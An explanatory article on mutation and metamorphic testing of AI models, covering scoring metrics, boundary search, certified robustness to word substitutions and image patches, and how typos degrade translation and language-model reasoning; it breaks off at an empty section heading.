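# Data mutation as a stress test for AI models: typos, paraphrases, entity swaps and image occlusion

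## What a mutation test is and how it is scored

In a mutation test of an AI model, researchers change a real input in a controlled way and compare the model's answer to the changed input with its answer to the original. The input may be a sentence, an exam question, a photograph, or a picture with a question about it. The change may be as small as two swapped letters or as large as a grey rectangle over half the picture. Researchers use these tests to find out how far a model's good behaviour extends beyond the exact inputs it has already been tested on.

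AI models are usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed collection of inputs with an answer key, and scored by the share they get right. Outside the laboratory, people type carelessly, word the same question in many ways, and ask about towns and products that aren't in the benchmark. Nobody has written down the right answers for nearly all of those inputs. But we can often tell how the answer should change, if at all, when an input is altered. A reader may be unsure whether a complaint to an airline is angry or merely disappointed, and still be certain that a misspelt word does not turn it into praise. Mutation tests rely on this more limited knowledge, which is much easier to get than an answer key.

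### The parts of a test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tweets to airlines to test several programs that label a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. In one tweet, a customer wanted JetBlue to be the first to fly to Cuba. This original input is the seed. The mutation operator is a rule that changes a seed in a defined way, here by replacing one place name with another. It produces a mutant, the same tweet with Canada in place of Cuba. The expected relation is what should hold between the program's answers to the seed and the mutant. Here the labels should be the same, because the customer's mood does not depend on the destination. The tester runs the program on both tweets, compares the labels and records the verdict, pass or fail.

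Images work in the same way. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Datamorphic Testing*, take a photograph of a face as the seed and an editing program that adds a pair of glasses as the operator. Face-recognition software should name the same person both times, and they write the expected relation as an equation, in which x is the photograph:

FaceOf(x) = FaceOf(AddGlasses(x))

Neither test requires knowing the correct label or the person's name. A pass is therefore weak evidence, because a program that calls every tweet positive will pass every test of this form. A failure is stronger evidence, because when two answers that should agree do not, at least one is wrong, although the test does not show which.

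That inference requires a valid mutant, one for which a competent person would agree that the expected relation holds. Validity can depend on what the software is for. Zhu and colleagues remark that automated passport control makes travellers remove anything that obscures the face, so adding glasses does not apply there. Later they list glasses among the abnormal conditions that passport software should cope with. Either view is defensible, but the tester has to choose one for the verdicts to be meaningful.

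### Origins in software testing

The method is older than its use on AI. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) built new tests from ones that a program had already passed, which testers usually set aside as uninformative. One of their examples is binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the number, and repeating. Their program has a bug that makes it skip one entry too many when it moves to the upper half. When it searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it looks at 15, skips 18, lands on 25 and returns the correct position. The new tests search for the neighbours of 25, which are 18 and 40, and the program finds neither.

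In that example the tester can easily check the answer. Software engineers call a means of checking an output an oracle. In a later review, *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) explain that the oracle problem arises when checking is impossible or impractical. Their example, from the 1998 report, is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network with two-way links. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the size of the network, so nobody can list them all to check the answer. But the shortest path from a to b must be as long as the shortest path from b to a. The tester runs the program in both directions, and if the two lengths differ, the program is faulty.

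A property like this, which links several inputs with their outputs, is called a metamorphic relation, and testing with such relations is called metamorphic testing. Even a very simple relation can be useful. Chen and colleagues report in the review that one such relation exposed over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two popular compilers (programs that translate source code into machine code).

In the review's strict sense, a metamorphic relation follows logically from the task, as the symmetry of path lengths does. No theorem connects a tweet about Cuba with a tweet about Canada, so that relation depends on how a sensible reader would interpret the two. This is the main difference between using the method on ordinary software and using it on AI, and much of the dispute over what failures mean stems from it.

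The word "mutation" comes from separate work by Shan and Zhu (2009). In *Generating Structurally Complex Test Cases By Data Mutation*, they needed inputs for testing an automated modelling tool, whose inputs are too structured for random generation to work well. They used existing test cases as seeds and wrote operators that altered them. Sun, Jin and colleagues point out in *Identifying Metamorphic Relations* that data mutation supplies plenty of new inputs, but the tester still needs an oracle to judge the outputs. In metamorphic testing, by contrast, testers could judge outputs once they had a relation, but they found it hard to think of good relations and of inputs to fit them.

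Zhu and colleagues combined the two methods for AI applications in the 2018 report and a 2019 conference paper, and called the result datamorphic testing. Their framework consists of a set of seeds, a set of datamorphisms, which are operators that make mutants, and a set of metamorphisms, which are relations used to judge the answers. Because the operators and relations are separate, a tester can write the glasses operator once, use it to test any supplier's software, and tighten or loosen the relation without changing the images.

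Zhu and colleagues tried the framework on four face-recognition systems. They made 2,600 mutants from 200 photographs, using 13 operators that changed features such as hair colour, beard and apparent age. Each system was required to give a mutant and its seed photograph a similarity score of at least 80 out of 100. Average scores ran from about 80 for SeetaFace to 99.7 for Tencent's service. These averages had a correlation of 0.99 with the systems' results on a separate collection of unedited photographs of other people, though the correlation is based on only four systems. The argument that the mutants were valid is weaker, because Zhu and colleagues inferred it from the high similarity scores given by the same systems they were testing. One operator turned a woman's face into a man's, and a human judge might well say the result was not the same person.

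Running many such tests requires record-keeping. *Morphy* (Zhu, Bayley and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that stores, for every test case, whether it is a seed or a mutant, which operator made it, which inputs it came from, and whether it passed each relation. Operators can also combine inputs or work on earlier mutants, so the number of test cases grows quickly. For example, an operator that takes the midpoint between two points turns 100 random seeds into a test set of 10,000 in a single round. The tool includes a routine that searches for the boundary, the places in the input space where a small change alters the answer.

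Data mutation is easy to confuse with some techniques that have similar names or methods. Program mutation testing plants artificial defects in the program, not the inputs, to check whether existing tests reveal them (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, 2017). Adversarial pixel noise is a pattern too faint to see, computed to mislead a model, whereas data mutation makes changes that one can describe in a few words, such as a missing letter or a covered corner. Training-data augmentation applies similar operators to a model's training examples to improve the model instead of measuring it.

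### CheckList and its three types of test

Ribeiro and colleagues drew on metamorphic testing for CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or recognising names, and probes each with up to three types of test.

A minimum functionality test uses no seed. The tester writes short sentences with known labels, often by filling in a template that yields "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of variants, and counts the errors. An invariance test applies an operator that should not change the answer, such as replacing Cuba with Canada. A directional expectation test applies an operator that should change the answer in a known direction. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, the sentiment score should not become more positive, and CheckList counts a failure only when the score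 rises by more than 0.1. The expected result can also be a specific answer. If the operator replaces England with Turkey in one of two duplicate questions about England's population, a duplicate detector should answer that the questions are not duplicates.

Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers with one another, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabelled tweets. Google's commercial sentiment service, as it stood in November 2019, failed 76.4% of the negation sentences, 20.8% of the place-name swaps and 34.6% of the tests with an added insult. The other four models in the comparison failed between 6.4% and 14.8% of the place-name swaps. One of them, the language model RoBERTa, scored 94.8% on the standard benchmark for the task but failed 54.8% of a set of plain items such as "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." These systems are now old, but the results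 still show that a model can score well on a benchmark and fail a test of one narrow ability. In a user study, practitioners who had CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

### A current catalogue of operators

CheckList came with a handful of ready-made operators and left users to write the rest. Many research groups have since written their own, so "typos" in one study may not be the same edit as "typos" in another. Tran (2026) tries to standardize the definitions with perturber, an open-source service from IBM Research that takes a text and the name of an operator and returns the mutated text. It does not run the model under test or compute a score. Its catalogue has 68 entries in eleven families.

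| Family | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | The seed itself, for reference |
| Word level | Words and spelling | "don't" becomes "dont" |
| Character | Letters and symbols | "hello" becomes "hll" |
| Formatting | Layout | Line breaks in mid-sentence |
| Schema | A machine-readable description of the output format | The order of the fields |
| Normalization | Equivalent written forms | "e.g." becomes "for example" |
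| Padding | The edges of the text | Blank lines before and after |
| Context | Framing in front of the text | An added phrase of urgency |
| Paraphrasing | Wording and grammar | Translation into another language and back |
| Reasoning | The way the task is put | A restatement with a double negative |
| Adversarial | Hidden additions | Outside the scope of robustness tests |

Each call applies exactly one operator, so if accuracy falls, the tester knows which change caused it. Making two changes takes two calls, and the order matters. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", but removing the space first gives "Helloworld". The rule-based operators always produce the same mutant from the same text and settings, so another group can repeat the test exactly. Sixteen operators, including the paraphrases, use a language model to rewrite the text and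 may produce a different mutant each time.

Tran also had a language model judge whether the mutants kept the meaning of their seeds. Formatting, normalization and padding scored a perfect 1.00, and word-level edits scored 0.74. The check used only six input texts, too few to give a firm rate for any single operator, but the lower score suggests that even small edits can change the meaning and make a mutant invalid.

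### Accuracy drop and flip rate

When researchers apply operators to a benchmark, they have an answer key for the seeds. If the expected relation is "same answer", the key also applies to the mutants, so they can sort every seed by whether the model answered it correctly before and after the change. Suppose a benchmark supplies 200 seeds, each with one mutant, and the counts are as follows.

| | Mutant correct | Mutant wrong | Total |
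|---|---|---|---|
| Seed correct | 142 | 28 | 170 |
| Seed wrong | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Accuracy is 85% on the seeds (170/200) and 75% on the mutants (150/200). The accuracy drop is the difference, ten percentage points. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong on the mutant, which is 16.5% (28/170).

The figures differ for two reasons. The flip rate has a smaller denominator because it excludes the 30 seeds the model originally got wrong. More importantly, newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones in the accuracy drop. If *b* correct answers become wrong and *r* wrong answers become correct across *N* seeds, the drop is (*b* − *r*)/*N*, which is zero whenever *b* equals *r*. If the model had corrected 28 of its earlier errors instead of eight, its accuracy would have stayed at 85% even though it still got 28 previously correct answers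 wrong.

One perturber operator replaces a word with another that people often confuse with it, such as "off" for "of". Tran tested it on 1,172 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.85 percentage points, a net loss of about ten correct answers, but around fifty answers changed on each model. One model had correctly chosen wind when asked which item is not a form of precipitation, but it switched to snow when the question began "Which off the following".

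The right figure depends on the purpose. An organisation that wants to know how many errors to expect from carelessly typed questions needs the accuracy on mutants, including repairs. Someone who has checked a model's answer once and wants to rely on it under slightly different wording needs the flip rate. The accuracy drop can make a weak model look more robust than it is, because the model has few correct answers to lose. A model that answers 40 of 200 seeds correctly and loses 20 of them, with no repairs, has the same ten-point drop as the model in the table but a flip rate of 50%.

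Flip rates from different studies are not always comparable. Some researchers count every change of answer, in either direction and over all seeds, which in the example would give at least 36 out of 200, or 18%. Some flips are also not caused by the operator, because many models give different answers when the same input is repeated (run-to-run variation).

### Worst-case accuracy

When each seed has several mutants, one can calculate worst-case accuracy, the share of seeds for which the model answers every tested mutant correctly.

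Suppose the tester adds two more operators to the example, and the model again gets 150 of 200 mutants right with each. Average accuracy on mutants stays at 75%. If the same 50 seeds fail every time, worst-case accuracy is also 75%. If each operator breaks a different 50, only 50 seeds survive all three and worst-case accuracy is 25%. If the failures are independent, it is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. You therefore can't tell from the average alone whether a model fails on the same seeds every time or fails on most seeds under at least one operator.

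Worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay level as the tester adds mutants. Under the same assumption of independence, ten operators would bring it below 6%, so the figure means little without the number of mutants used. Invalid mutants also distort this score more than any other. If one mutant in twenty is invalid and each seed has ten mutants, about 40% of seeds will have at least one invalid mutant, and a model may fail each of those seeds by giving a sensible answer to a flawed question.

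Even with flawless mutants, the result is only an upper limit on the model's robustness, because an untried mutant may still break a seed that survived all the others. Only a certificate, a proof that no mutant in a defined set can change the model's answer, rules that out.

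## Finding the boundary: what testing and proof can establish

Accuracy drop, flip rate and worst-case accuracy measure failures only among the mutants a tester tried. To learn where failures begin, the tester has to search for that boundary directly.

### Halving the gap between two answers

Zhu and Bayley (2020), in *Exploratory Datamorphic Testing of Classification Applications*, give a search method for programs that sort inputs into classes. Call the program P, and let dist(a, b) measure how far apart two inputs are. The inputs a and b form a boundary pair if

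P(a) ≠ P(b) and dist(a, b) ≤ δ

where δ is a small distance that the tester chooses. The search starts with two inputs, x and y, that the program puts in different classes.

1. Make the midpoint of x and y, and call it z.
2. Run the program on z.
3. If z and x have different classes, replace y with z. Otherwise, replace x with z.
4. Repeat with the new pair.

Because x and y have different classes, z's class must differ from at least one of theirs, so each round leaves a pair with different classes and a smaller gap. Suppose no two inputs are more than d apart, and the distance from a midpoint to either end is at most 1/c of the distance between the ends, where c is greater than 1. After n rounds, the gap is then at most d/cⁿ. For ordinary averages of numbers, c is 2.

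Zhu and Bayley's running example is a program that colours each point of a rectangle red, black or blue. The rectangle is 2π wide and 2 high, so its diagonal is about 6.6. After 20 halvings, the two points in a pair are at most 6.6/2²⁰ apart, or about six millionths. Zhu and Bayley obtained 641 boundary pairs from 1,000 random pairs of points. The other 359 pairs had the same colour at both ends, so the halving method could not be applied to them.

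Another version of the search starts from one input and applies an operator repeatedly until the class changes, then halves the last step. With an operator that moves a point upwards by 0.2, 1,000 directed walks gave only 161 boundary pairs, because many walks never reached another class. 1,000 random walks, in which each step could go in any of four directions, gave 805. In experiments on ten small programs, directed walks took 54 to 404 program runs per boundary pair, and random walks took 14 to 45.

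The proof guarantees that the two inputs in each pair lie on opposite sides of a boundary, but not that the search has found every boundary. If the answer changes three times between x and y, halving finds only one of those changes. A person still has to judge whether the boundary is in the right place. The method also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input.

### Severity ladders for text

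Halving works for numbers and pixels because any two values have an average. A tester can also halve the range of severity for a single operator. If a model recognises a photograph with 10% of it covered but fails at 50%, the next test covers 30%.

Text has no natural midpoint. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu and Bayley, 2021) extends the search to 48 machine-learning models and defines a midpoint for non-numeric features by taking elements from each input in turn wherever the two differ. Applied word by word to "My flight left on time" and "They lost both our bags", this rule gives "My lost left our time". A sentiment model will label that string, so the search can continue, but no reader could say what the label should be. Zhu and Bayley deliberately allow impossible inputs, such as a person two metres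 tall who weighs 20 kilograms, because they show how software reacts to input errors, but such inputs reveal little about where a model starts to fail on ordinary language.

A severity ladder avoids midpoints. The tester makes mutants of increasing severity and notes the level at which accuracy drops sharply. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, built a five-level ladder from 100 grade-school mathematics problems. For most kinds of change, severity is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters in the seed and mutant and T is the combined length of the two texts. A language model wrote the mutants, and Golsefid assigned each to a level by its measured severity, so a mutant requested at level 3 might count as level 2 if it was milder than intended. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed automatic checks.

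Golsefid defines a model's Collapse Point as the lowest mutation level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the seeds. For example, phi4-mini, a small open-weight model, solved 72.3% of the seeds, so its threshold is 57.8%. The table gives the Collapse Points for the mutations that should not change the answer.

| Kind of change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
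|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | None | None | None | None |
| Typing noise | None | None | None | Level 2 |
| Formatting | None | None | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | Level 1 | None |
| Extra background | None | None | Level 3 | None |
| Contradictory instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |

All four models are well behind those of late 2026, so the levels are out of date. The pattern is still informative because it shows that a model can tolerate much more of one mutation operator than another. For example, gpt-4o-mini coped with heavy typing noise but not with a few irrelevant sentences.

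A ladder of severity levels locates the boundary much more roughly than repeated halving does. The Collapse Point is an average over many problems, and the answer to any single problem may flip at a lower or higher level. The irrelevant-sentence mutation had about 120 tests per level, so the margin of error near the threshold is roughly eight percentage points, enough to move a Collapse Point by a level. Severity also measures how many characters change rather than how much the meaning does, so inserting "not" counts as a tiny change, while a faithful paraphrase can count as a severe one.

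### What random sampling can show

Both methods leave nearly all possible mutants untried. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable substitutes, each position has six options, counting the original word. The sentence then has 6²⁰ versions, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, and testing a million of them per second would take more than a century. Real texts are often longer, and the film reviews used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) have a median of 10³¹ permitted versions.

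If a model correctly answers 300 mutants drawn at random, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. This is because a model with failure rate p would answer all 300 correctly with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 mutants without a failure. But 1% of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible mutants is 37 trillion, so a model that passes the 300-mutant test could still fail on trillions of others, and a heuristic search may find one quickly.

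The limit also applies only to mutants drawn in the same way. If the tester gives all 6²⁰ versions an equal chance of being drawn, nearly 17 of the 20 words change on average. Only 100 versions differ from the seed by a single word, so a sample of 300 will almost certainly contain none. A tester who cares about small edits would do better to try them all, since only 4,850 versions have one or two changed words.

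### Certificates for word substitutions

Jia and colleagues obtain certificates for word substitutions, without running the model on every mutant, by a method called interval bound propagation.

A neural network for text first turns each word into a list of numbers. For each position in the sentence, the method looks up the lists for the original word and all its substitutes, and records the lowest and highest value of each number. From these ranges it works out how low and how high each result in the next layer can go, and repeats this for each layer up to the final score.

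For example, suppose that one number lies between 1 and 3 and another between −1 and 1, whichever substitutes the tester picks. If the next layer computes twice the first number minus the second, the result must lie between 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 and 2 × 3 − (−1) = 7. If that result is the final score, and a score above zero means "positive", no combination of substitutes can make the model classify the review as negative.

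The ranges are often wider than necessary. A number minus itself is always zero, but if the method treats the two copies as separate quantities between 1 and 3, it gives a range from −2 to 2. This slack can grow from layer to layer, so certification can fail even when no failing mutant exists.

Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the final range narrow. Their best network was correct and certified on 74.2% of 1,000 film reviews, and it remained correct on 75.0% under a heuristic search for failing mutants. Its worst-case accuracy over all permitted substitutions must lie between those two figures. For a similar network with ordinary training, the figures were 0.1% and 7.9%. Adding random mutants to the training data raised accuracy under search to 35.2%, but only 0.3% of reviews were certified.

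The proof took five seconds for the 1,000 reviews, while the search took over three hours. But the proof covers only the listed substitutes, at most eight for each word. It does not cover inserted words, deleted words or rewritten sentences. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same technique to character substitutions.

### Certificates for a covered patch

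For images, Levine and Feizi (2020) use a vote in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. Their system blanks out all of the picture except a vertical strip, classifies the strip with a neural network, and repeats this with the strip in every possible position. Each classification is a vote, and the class with the most votes wins. A small patch can touch only some of the strips, so it can change only some of the votes.

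Suppose a picture is 32 pixels wide, each strip is 4 columns wide, and a square patch 5 columns wide covers columns 10 to 14. A strip can start at any column, because one that runs past the right edge continues on the left, so there are 32 strips and 32 votes. The strips that touch the patch start at columns 7 to 14, which makes eight. In general, a patch m columns wide touches m + s − 1 strips of width s, here 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

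In the worst case, all eight votes move from the winner to the runner-up. Each move cuts the lead by two, so the patch can cut it by at most 16, and any lead above 16 is safe. If "cat" beats "dog" by 22 votes to 5, the worst patch leaves "cat" ahead by 14 to 13, and the system can issue a certificate. With 20 votes to 6, the result could become 12 to 14, and it cannot. (A lead of exactly 16 could end in a tie, which a fixed rule settles.)

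The argument holds for any patch anywhere in the picture, whether it is a plain grey square, a sticker or a pattern designed to mislead the network. However, the lead needed for safety grows with the patch's width. A patch 9 columns wide touches 12 strips, so the lead must exceed 24 of the 32 votes.

### What certificates cost and how far they reach

Certified accuracy is the share of seeds that a system answers correctly and can also certify. The table shows it next to the same system's accuracy on unchanged seeds. The first two rows are from Jia and colleagues, and the others are from Levine and Feizi.

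| Task | Mutants covered | Accuracy on seeds | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Listed word substitutions | 81% | 74.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Listed word substitutions | 79% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs 32 pixels wide | Any 5 × 5 patch | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet, larger photographs in 1,000 classes | Any 42 × 42 patch | 44.6% | 13.9% |

Obtaining these guarantees also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. With normal training, the two text networks scored 89% and 83% on the seeds. The ImageNet system, which never processes a whole picture at once, scored 44.6%, whereas an uncertified defence against patches reached 71%. Users of the certified system would accept many more errors on everyday photographs in return for a guarantee on about one in seven.

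Later work on images lessened this drawback. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), strip voting works better and faster with vision transformers, a newer type of network, and doesn't substantially reduce ordinary accuracy. Other methods give more fragile guarantees. PatchGuard's protection disappears entirely if the patch is even slightly larger than its designers assumed, according to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021).

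In language, interval bounds scaled poorly with model size. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they gave no usable result for BERT, a language model from 2018, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. Voting scales better because it needs only a model's answers, not its internal numbers. With SAFER, an early voting method, accuracy on the seeds fell from 96% to 82%.

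In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied voting to GPT-3.5, an older commercial model from OpenAI. Their program shortens the input to its most important words, makes 1,000 variants by replacing some of these with synonyms, and discards variants whose meaning seems to have changed. It then takes a vote over the model's answers and uses the margin to calculate, with 95% confidence, how many changed words the result can withstand. The average was 1.58 words for short film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for mathematics problems.

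These numbers are small given 1,000 variants per input, and they apply to the vote over shortened inputs, not to a single answer from GPT-3.5. The proof also assumes that two versions of a sentence produce the same variant whenever the words left in place are the same. This assumption is reasonable if the program fills the gaps using the surrounding words, but less so if it looks up synonyms of the removed words, because those words may differ between the two versions.

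A weaker kind of guarantee applies to a population of inputs as a whole, not to each input. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports such guarantees for three open-weight models with seven to eight billion parameters, under changes to format and text.

Long written answers are even harder to certify. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) deals with altered training data, but the difficulty it describes also applies to altered inputs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects all the later ones. A certificate that required identical text would count a harmless change to the opening word as a failure. A more useful certificate would have to define which differences matter, such as a dose of 2.3 grams instead of 2.2.

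### When a model ignores too much

A certificate guarantees the same answer for every mutant in its set, including any whose correct answer is different. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) argued that neural networks have two opposite faults: they react to changes that do not matter and fail to react to changes that do. A later paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), showed that fixing the first fault can make the second worse. Its extreme example is a classifier that never changes its answer, like the program that calls every tweet positive.

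*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why this conflict arises. Developers usually make a model ignore all changes up to some size, so they need a measure of size, such as the total difference between pixels. Simple measures match human judgement poorly. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the pixels by the same total amount as noise too faint to see. If developers set the limit below that amount, the noise may still mislead the model, but if they set it higher, the model has to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

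A better distance measure would remove the conflict, but finding a perfect one is as hard as the original classification task. A perfect measure would place every goldfinch picture closer to other goldfinch pictures than to anything else, so one could classify any picture correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One model had a certificate for 87% of the test digits, covering any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. They made 100 mutants within that limit using an automated method that pushed each digit towards a similar-looking digit of another class. They edited another 50 by hand, and 40 people labelled samples of the mutants.

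People gave a new label to 37% of the automated mutants and 88% of the handmade ones. The certified model kept the original label for 96% of the automated mutants, as expected from its proof, so it agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade mutants, about the same as random guessing. The proof was mathematically correct, but many of the mutants it covered were invalid.

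Robust models without certificates showed the same weakness. When mutants altered only a few pixels but changed the label people gave, an ordinary network matched the new label on 80% of them, while five networks designed to resist small changes matched it on 27% to 58%. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data helped, but the networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

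It is uncertain how far this applies to other tasks. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness to large pixel changes. Measuring the same fault in language models would require experiments with answer-changing edits. Still, word substitutions carry a similar risk. Jia and colleagues considered treating all words linked by a chain of permitted substitutes as the same word. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this would have put 19,122 in a single group, including both "excellent" and "terrible". They instead allowed each word to be replaced only once, by a permitted substitute for the original, so that small changes could not add up to a reversal of meaning.

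## Typos and scrambled text

Hurried typing produces misspelt words, unlike word substitutions of the kind that Jia and colleagues certified. Readers usually get past small slips without effort, so the expected relation is an unchanged answer. A short program can make thousands of such mutants from any text. These are the main operators.

| Operator | Example |
|---|---|
| Letter swap | "problem" becomes "porblem" |
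| Deletion | "whale" becomes "whle" |
| Insertion | "whale" becomes "wxhale" |
| Neighbouring-key error | "reason" becomes "reaspn" |
| Scrambling | "noise" becomes "iones" |
| Split word | "something" becomes "some thing" |
| Merged words | "of the" becomes "ofthe" |
| Natural misspelling | German "trotzdem" becomes "trozdem" |

Natural misspellings come from collections of real errors, such as those corrected in Wikipedia's edit histories. The other operators need only a rule to apply to randomly chosen words. Severity is usually the percentage of words altered, often with one error per word. At 10%, a 20-word question has two misspelt words, and nearly all of its letters are still correct.

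### From letters to tokens

Most language models do not receive letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and joins neighbouring pieces according to rules learned from a large body of text. Here is a made-up miniature tokenizer with seven rules, which it applies in order:

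1. o + r → or
2. p + r → pr
3. o + b → ob
4. l + e → le
5. le + m → lem
6. pr + ob → prob
7. prob + lem → problem

In "problem", no *o* comes directly before an *r*, so rule 1 does not apply, and the other six rules build the whole word as a single token. In "porblem", rule 1 joins the *o* to the *r*. Rules 2 and 3 then have nothing to join, rules 4 and 5 still make "lem", and the last two rules do not apply because there is no "prob". The result is four tokens: p, or, b, lem. The model receives four numbers, none of which is the number for "problem", and has to infer the word from the pieces and the context.

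Real vocabularies hold tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so different models can split the same typo into different tokens. An extra "um" at the start of a question has a much smaller effect, since it adds a token or two and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

### Machine translation, 2017 to 2019

In the best-known early experiment, which set the pattern for later work, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested three systems on translating transcripts of TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Their paper, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, scored the results with BLEU, which rates how closely a translation matches a human one from 0 to 100.

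Swapping two letters in every German word of four letters or more cut the score of Nematus, a leading token-based translation system, from 34.2 to 3.4. One neighbouring-key error per word cut it to 0.6. To test natural errors, Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word that had a recorded misspelling, about 40% of the German test words, and Nematus scored 10.7. The scores of two letter-based systems also collapsed. A German speaker easily translated a sentence with scrambled words that all three systems failed to translate.

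Belinkov and Bisk then retrained one of the letter-based systems on text with errors. The table gives its German BLEU scores.

| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled words | Neighbouring keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled words | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Neighbouring keys | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
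| All three, mixed | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Retraining almost solved the problem for the kinds of error included in the training text but did little for other kinds. Only training on natural errors helped with natural errors, and even that result overstates the improvement, because the training and test texts drew their misspellings from the same list. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural German errors and found that 34% came from the sound of the word and 32% were missing letters, two kinds that their synthetic operators did not produce.

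Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, showed that training on better-chosen synthetic errors helps translation models handle natural ones. They left 60% of training words clean and gave each of the rest a random character deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. On German text with as many natural errors as their list of such errors allowed, BLEU rose from 12.5 to 23.3, while the score on clean text fell by 0.7. Without deletions in the training mixture, BLEU on the noisy text was 15.0. The training made no clear difference on Reddit posts, which depart from standard French and English mostly through slang, new words and emoticons rather than typing errors.

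Karpukhin and colleagues also tested text with fewer misspellings, which caused smaller losses. The system trained on clean text lost 1.5 BLEU points when 2.4% of German words were misspelt, 6.3 points at 10%, and 21.7 points at 39%.

### Typos in questions that need reasoning

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that the problem persists, even though language models have since learned from vast amounts of web text that includes typing errors. (This is a different Zhu from the one who developed datamorphic testing.) They used four benchmarks: GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems; BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage; PIQA, which offers two ways of doing an everyday task; and HellaSwag, which asks how a short text continues. Their operators were neighbouring-key errors, letter swaps and filler phrases such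 as "you know".

The main experiment tested four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each benchmark, at severities from 5% to 30% of words. At 10%, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest of the four, fell from 84.5% on GSM8K to 70.6% with key errors, 56.9% with swaps and 84.0% with filler. The drops on BoolQ were about seven points. At 30%, Qwen3.5-9B solved fewer than one in five GSM8K problems, and it did no better than guessing on PIQA with key errors.

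Larger commercial models lost less accuracy, but they still lost some. When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote out its working, it solved 90% of the GSM8K seeds, 86% of the mutants with key errors and 70% of those with swaps. Zhu and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, with reasoning mode off and on. The table gives accuracy in percent at 10% severity.

| Benchmark | Off: seeds | Off: keys | Off: swaps | On: seeds | On: keys | On: swaps |
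|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| Average | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning worsens the damage from key errors, which lowered scores by an average of 14.7 points with reasoning on and 9.3 with it off. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading forward. Their table is good evidence that reasoning does not remove the problem, but only weak evidence that it makes the problem worse. Each score rests on 100 questions, so a score near 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, and on PIQA performance held up better with reasoning on.

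### The attention-diversion account

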